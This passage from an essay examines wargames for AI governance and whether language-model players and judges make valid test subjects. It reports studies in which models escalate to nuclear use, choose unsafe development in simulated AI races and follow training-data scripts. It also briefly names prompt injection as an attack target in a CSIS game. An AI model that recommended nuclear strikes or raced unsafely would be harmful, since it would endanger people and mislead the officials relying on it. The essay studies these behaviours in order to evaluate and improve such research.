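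If teams cheated in 80 per cent of the groups that heard the question and in 40 per cent of those that did not, the question would account for half of the cheating in the usual version. If teams cheated in about 80 per cent of groups in all four versions, neither the question nor the known ending would explain the cheating, and the lesson would be much stronger.

To detect a drop from 80 to 40 per cent reliably, the organisers would need about 20 groups with the question and 20 without. The same 40 groups could test the effect of the known ending, as long as the two changes don't affect each other much. That is nearly as many games as in the whole Intelligence Rising study, although each could be much shorter. Detecting a drop from 80 to 60 per cent would take about 160 groups. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments, funders and think tanks to invest in experimental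 wargames to study how AI affects decisions in nuclear crises. Experimental games about AI treaties would need similar investment.

Schneider and colleagues also made their cyber weapon unrealistically powerful, so that if it had no effect on players, a weaker one probably wouldn't either. Organisers could similarly tell some extra groups that inspectors catch every violation. If those teams still cheated, better detection alone would not save the treaty, and the next version should change the penalties or what each side stands to lose by complying.

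All of these groups would still be playing under one treaty that the organisers wrote. The organisers could repeat the experiment with another treaty, and with Chinese players in China. This would show whether Chinese groups cheat for different reasons or object to terms that Western players accepted on China's behalf, which the organisers could not learn from more games in London or Washington.

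## Can AI players make the games a better test?

The experiment on treaty cheating would need at least 40 groups of people, but language models could play that many games in an afternoon. Organisers could give every player the same briefing, replay the game with a single rule changed, and keep a written record of each private message and stated reason. League and Dawson (2026) write in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that models can complete hundreds of runs in hours, while people complete dozens over months. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States and want designers to treat wargames as scientific experiments.

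*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Snow Globe, software that lets AI, people or a mix of the two handle every stage of a game, from writing the scenario to analysing the results. One of its first test cases was a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident. In *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), three AI agents played a simple game under five different rules about who bears the consequences. The agents could not talk or form coalitions, so the researchers could attribute changes in behaviour to the rule. Governance games consist largely of talk and coalitions, which makes a rule's effect much harder to isolate.

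Repeating a game also does not remove bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. If a model cheats on a treaty in 800 of 1,000 games, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its cheating rate runs from about 77 to 82 per cent. But that rate is for one model with one set of instructions, and officials might cheat half as often.

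### Red Kraken plays Beijing

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran a game in which US representatives from both parties played Washington against an AI agent playing Beijing. The representatives came from two House committees, Homeland Security and the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. CSIS had trained the agent, called Red Kraken, on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Another agent tried to predict the American moves.

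CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a crisis in the summer of 2027. A Chinese military exercise has in effect quarantined Taiwan, and American intelligence has detected preparations for cyberattacks on the transport networks that US forces need to mobilise. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI, such as logistics optimisation and prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads). A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent.

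1. The Americans spread their defences across both kinds of target. Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running.
2. The Americans protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, terminals and the government.
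3. The Americans still defended broadly. Red Kraken attacked undefended AI logistics software, including the data used to forecast demand and route cargo, so that people would make decisions on corrupted information.

CSIS concluded that China could slow an American mobilisation while keeping its intentions unclear, and that an adaptive opponent made the game more realistic. It wants Congress to fund games like this across the security and transport agencies, and to test the relevant parts of a bill against an AI adversary while drafting it. It also recommends lasting legislation on sharing information about cyber threats, and federal contracts that require secure backups and manual procedures for when software fails.

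The token rule probably produced some of this. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on every target. The attacker can win any five targets by putting six tokens on each. Concentrating tokens beats spreading them under this rule, whether the attacker is an AI trained on Chinese doctrine or a person. The decision by the members of Congress to leave the commercial services exposed is more informative, because they made that choice themselves.

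CSIS also says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, noting that the attack on the ports resembled the work of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China. But an agent trained on past Chinese operations will tend to produce attacks that resemble them. Testing the imitation would require comparing the agent's choices with Chinese decisions that were not in its training data. CSIS reports playing the game only once, so the exercise did not use the main advantage of AI players.

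The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an earlier exercise that tested the imitation itself. In November 2025, defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-run Russian team in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The institute wanted to know whether an off-the-shelf system with a little preparation could be a credible adversary. It gave the system a weighted model of Russian priorities, institutions and limits on escalation, so how the AI played Russia also depended on what its Western designers believed about the country.

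### Where escalation comes from

In most studies that let models play nuclear powers, the models readily use nuclear weapons. Kenneth Payne ran a tournament for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) between Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since replaced by newer models. Payne explains in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that the players could announce one intention and then do something else, and that they remembered earlier shocks. They produced about 760,000 words of reasoning. League and Dawson report that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulations.

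League and Dawson expected the same when they put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border. They tried three set-ups:

- Both sides chose their own aims. They avoided war, though there were nuclear demonstrations.
- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The two sides again found a way out, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit goal, to settle the dispute on its own terms. This time the players used nuclear weapons.

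Payne attributes escalation to the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie suspect the training text, which contains a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suggest that the game's objectives might be responsible. They say they cannot tell which explanation is right, because they ran each set-up only a few times and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only the goals and the menu.

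The same question about scores and goals arose in the human nuclear wargames, and it applies to Intelligence Rising too. Organisers could have models play the game with and without its winning conditions to see whether removing them slows the race. If the difference were large, organisers would at least know which rule to test on people first.

### How closely models resemble people

Comparisons of AI and human players have had mixed results. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) found considerable agreement between models and human players in a wargame, but also significant differences. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) describes a simulated crisis between the United States, China and Taiwan in which the human playing the United States opened with sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party. One model did the same, while other models' opening moves ranged from pressing allies for trade limits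 to halving exports of semiconductor technology.

Small changes in the instructions can affect an AI player's decisions more than the crisis does. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on striking a defenceless opponent. In contested scenarios, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 93 per cent of the time in English. The rate fell to 37 per cent when the English prompt included an instruction to reason in Japanese. Five other models recommended launching in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

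Models may also repeat what they have read. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened in the game. This is a problem for AI governance games, because a model that has read AI 2027 may have China steal the weights at the same point as in that scenario.

Panda and Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that wargame data are fundamentally human data, since players bring beliefs and a tolerance for risk shaped by their careers and cultures. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that people forget things and hold grudges, sometimes against the facilitator, and that a model's much greater knowledge makes it a worse stand-in for an official. She doubts that models will ever run these games as well as a professional. That is a bold prediction given the pace of progress. Organisers could imitate some of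 these human traits, for instance by giving an AI minister only the facts a busy minister would remember, but they would still have to show that the imitation works. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used AI agents to simulate people, 15 of which relied on plausibility alone as evidence that the simulation worked.

### Companies in a simulated race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to an AI-played version of these governance games. In each round, two AI companies choose between safe and unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe development moves a company forward by 1, while unsafe development moves it forward by 1.5 and brings a higher payoff in that round. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so nobody knows which round will be the last.

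The company in front wins a prize of 100 but may then lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the company chose unsafe development, multiplied by a ceiling of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 90 per cent ceiling, a winner that was unsafe in a third of its rounds loses everything 30 per cent of the time.

Pham and colleagues compared seven models, each of which played 30 races against copies of itself, with 340 people from an earlier experiment. In the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 73 to 83 per cent for the Gemini models. People also varied much more. All eleven of the common patterns of play that the researchers found occurred among the people, while every Claude Opus 5 player fell into one of two. Filling every seat with the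 same model would therefore leave out much of the disagreement that makes a human game hard to predict.

Races with three to five companies bear on whether the side that is behind takes more risks, which matters a great deal in Intelligence Rising. When the instructions didn't describe the company's executive, GPT-5-nano was unsafe 33 per cent of the time when last and 20 per cent when leading. When they described an executive with a strong appetite for risk, the order reversed, to 50 per cent when last and 63 per cent when leading, so a designer could get either result by rewriting the role.

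Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model understood the game before interpreting its choices. The small model they checked, Qwen2.5-7B, was right 97 per cent of the time when recalling the rules but only 22 per cent of the time when working out the next state of the race. Today's strongest models would probably do far better, but the check takes little effort and any organiser could copy it.

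This race has no government, treaty, inspector or thief, and a setback harms only the company that suffers it, so it can't test a goal meant to protect everyone else. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to governance by studying how AI agents behave in a game about regulation. No published simulation seems to have had models negotiate a verified AI treaty and then break it, or compared outcomes with and without protection of model weights.

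### AI as the judge

AI could also take over adjudication, which human facilitators may have to rush. According to the US Army War College's publication War Room (2026), a few of the college's seminars used language models to speed up rulings in the 2026 academic year, after games with strict rules had produced mixed results.

But the phrasing of a move can lead AI judges to misapply the rules, as *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) found when it tested them on a horror role-playing game. In a governance game, one player might write "our inspectors search the site" and another "our inspectors search the site and uncover the hidden chips". The second player has included the result in the move, and a judge that accepts it rewards the wording rather than a better inspection plan. Having judges only adjust a number from the rulebook might partly help,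 since Epstein found that they are more consistent when they do this.

### Five ways an AI-run game can mislead

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that a game with AI players or judges is dangerous because the model's language determines both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the game. The paper names five failure modes, which could look like this in a game about AI governance:

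- Decision laundering: a ministry that already favours licensing runs 500 games, announces that licensing worked in 400 of them, and no longer has to defend the choice as its own.
- Adjudication opacity: the AI judge rules that satellites missed a secret data centre and gives a fluent explanation, but nobody can tell which assumption decided the matter.
- Role collapse: the players of Washington, Beijing and a reckless company all drift into the manner of a helpful assistant, and sign a treaty that their real counterparts would have fought over for years.
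- Escalation through adjudication: China sends ships towards Taiwan as a warning, the judge describes a blockade, and the American player responds to the blockade.
- Failure of strategic imagination: every company lobbies against the licensing rule, and none thinks of renting a data centre abroad in a subsidiary's name.

Matlin concludes that no such game should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit. Ordinary benchmarks would not be enough. For a licensing game, a convincing case might show that the judge's rulings on hidden data centres match those of experts on satellites and power grids, that the result holds when the model and wording change, and that human groups respond to the rule in the same direction as the AI players. CSIS's proposal to test bills against an AI adversary would need a similar safety case.

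The demand is reasonable for claims about how often a policy works, but it seems too strict for claims that a policy has a loophole. If an AI player uses a foreign subsidiary to get around a draft licensing law, the drafters can read the law to check whether the loophole exists, without having to trust the player or believe that it resembles a chief executive.

### The case for using them anyway

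League and Dawson argue that AI play should be compared with human play, which has its own uncontrolled biases, rather than with perfection. Organisers can specify an AI player's background, swap in a model from another company and see whether the result changes. Other researchers could also rerun a published game with the assumptions they prefer, which they can't do with the human players once a game is over. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) suggests using such simulations to find questions that users had not thought to ask, rather than to predict the future.

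AI will also be present in real crises. League and Dawson expect people and AI systems to make many future decisions together, so a game without AI advisers would misrepresent how a government decides. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes games that let intelligence officers try out AI assistants at low risk. Matlin, too, accepts wargames as stress tests for AI agents that influence decisions. A model could also take the AI's role in the AI 2027 exercises. It couldn't think like a superintelligence, and neither could Adler, but it could control many copies at once and keep track of a dozen conversations.

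For testing governance goals, the most promising use of AI players is to choose which experiments to run with people. Organisers could try 20 changes to a treaty game, running each one 200 times on each of several models, and then recruit 40 human groups to test the change that had the largest effect. They should also test with people one of the changes that made no difference to any model, in case the models were only repeating an ending from their training data.
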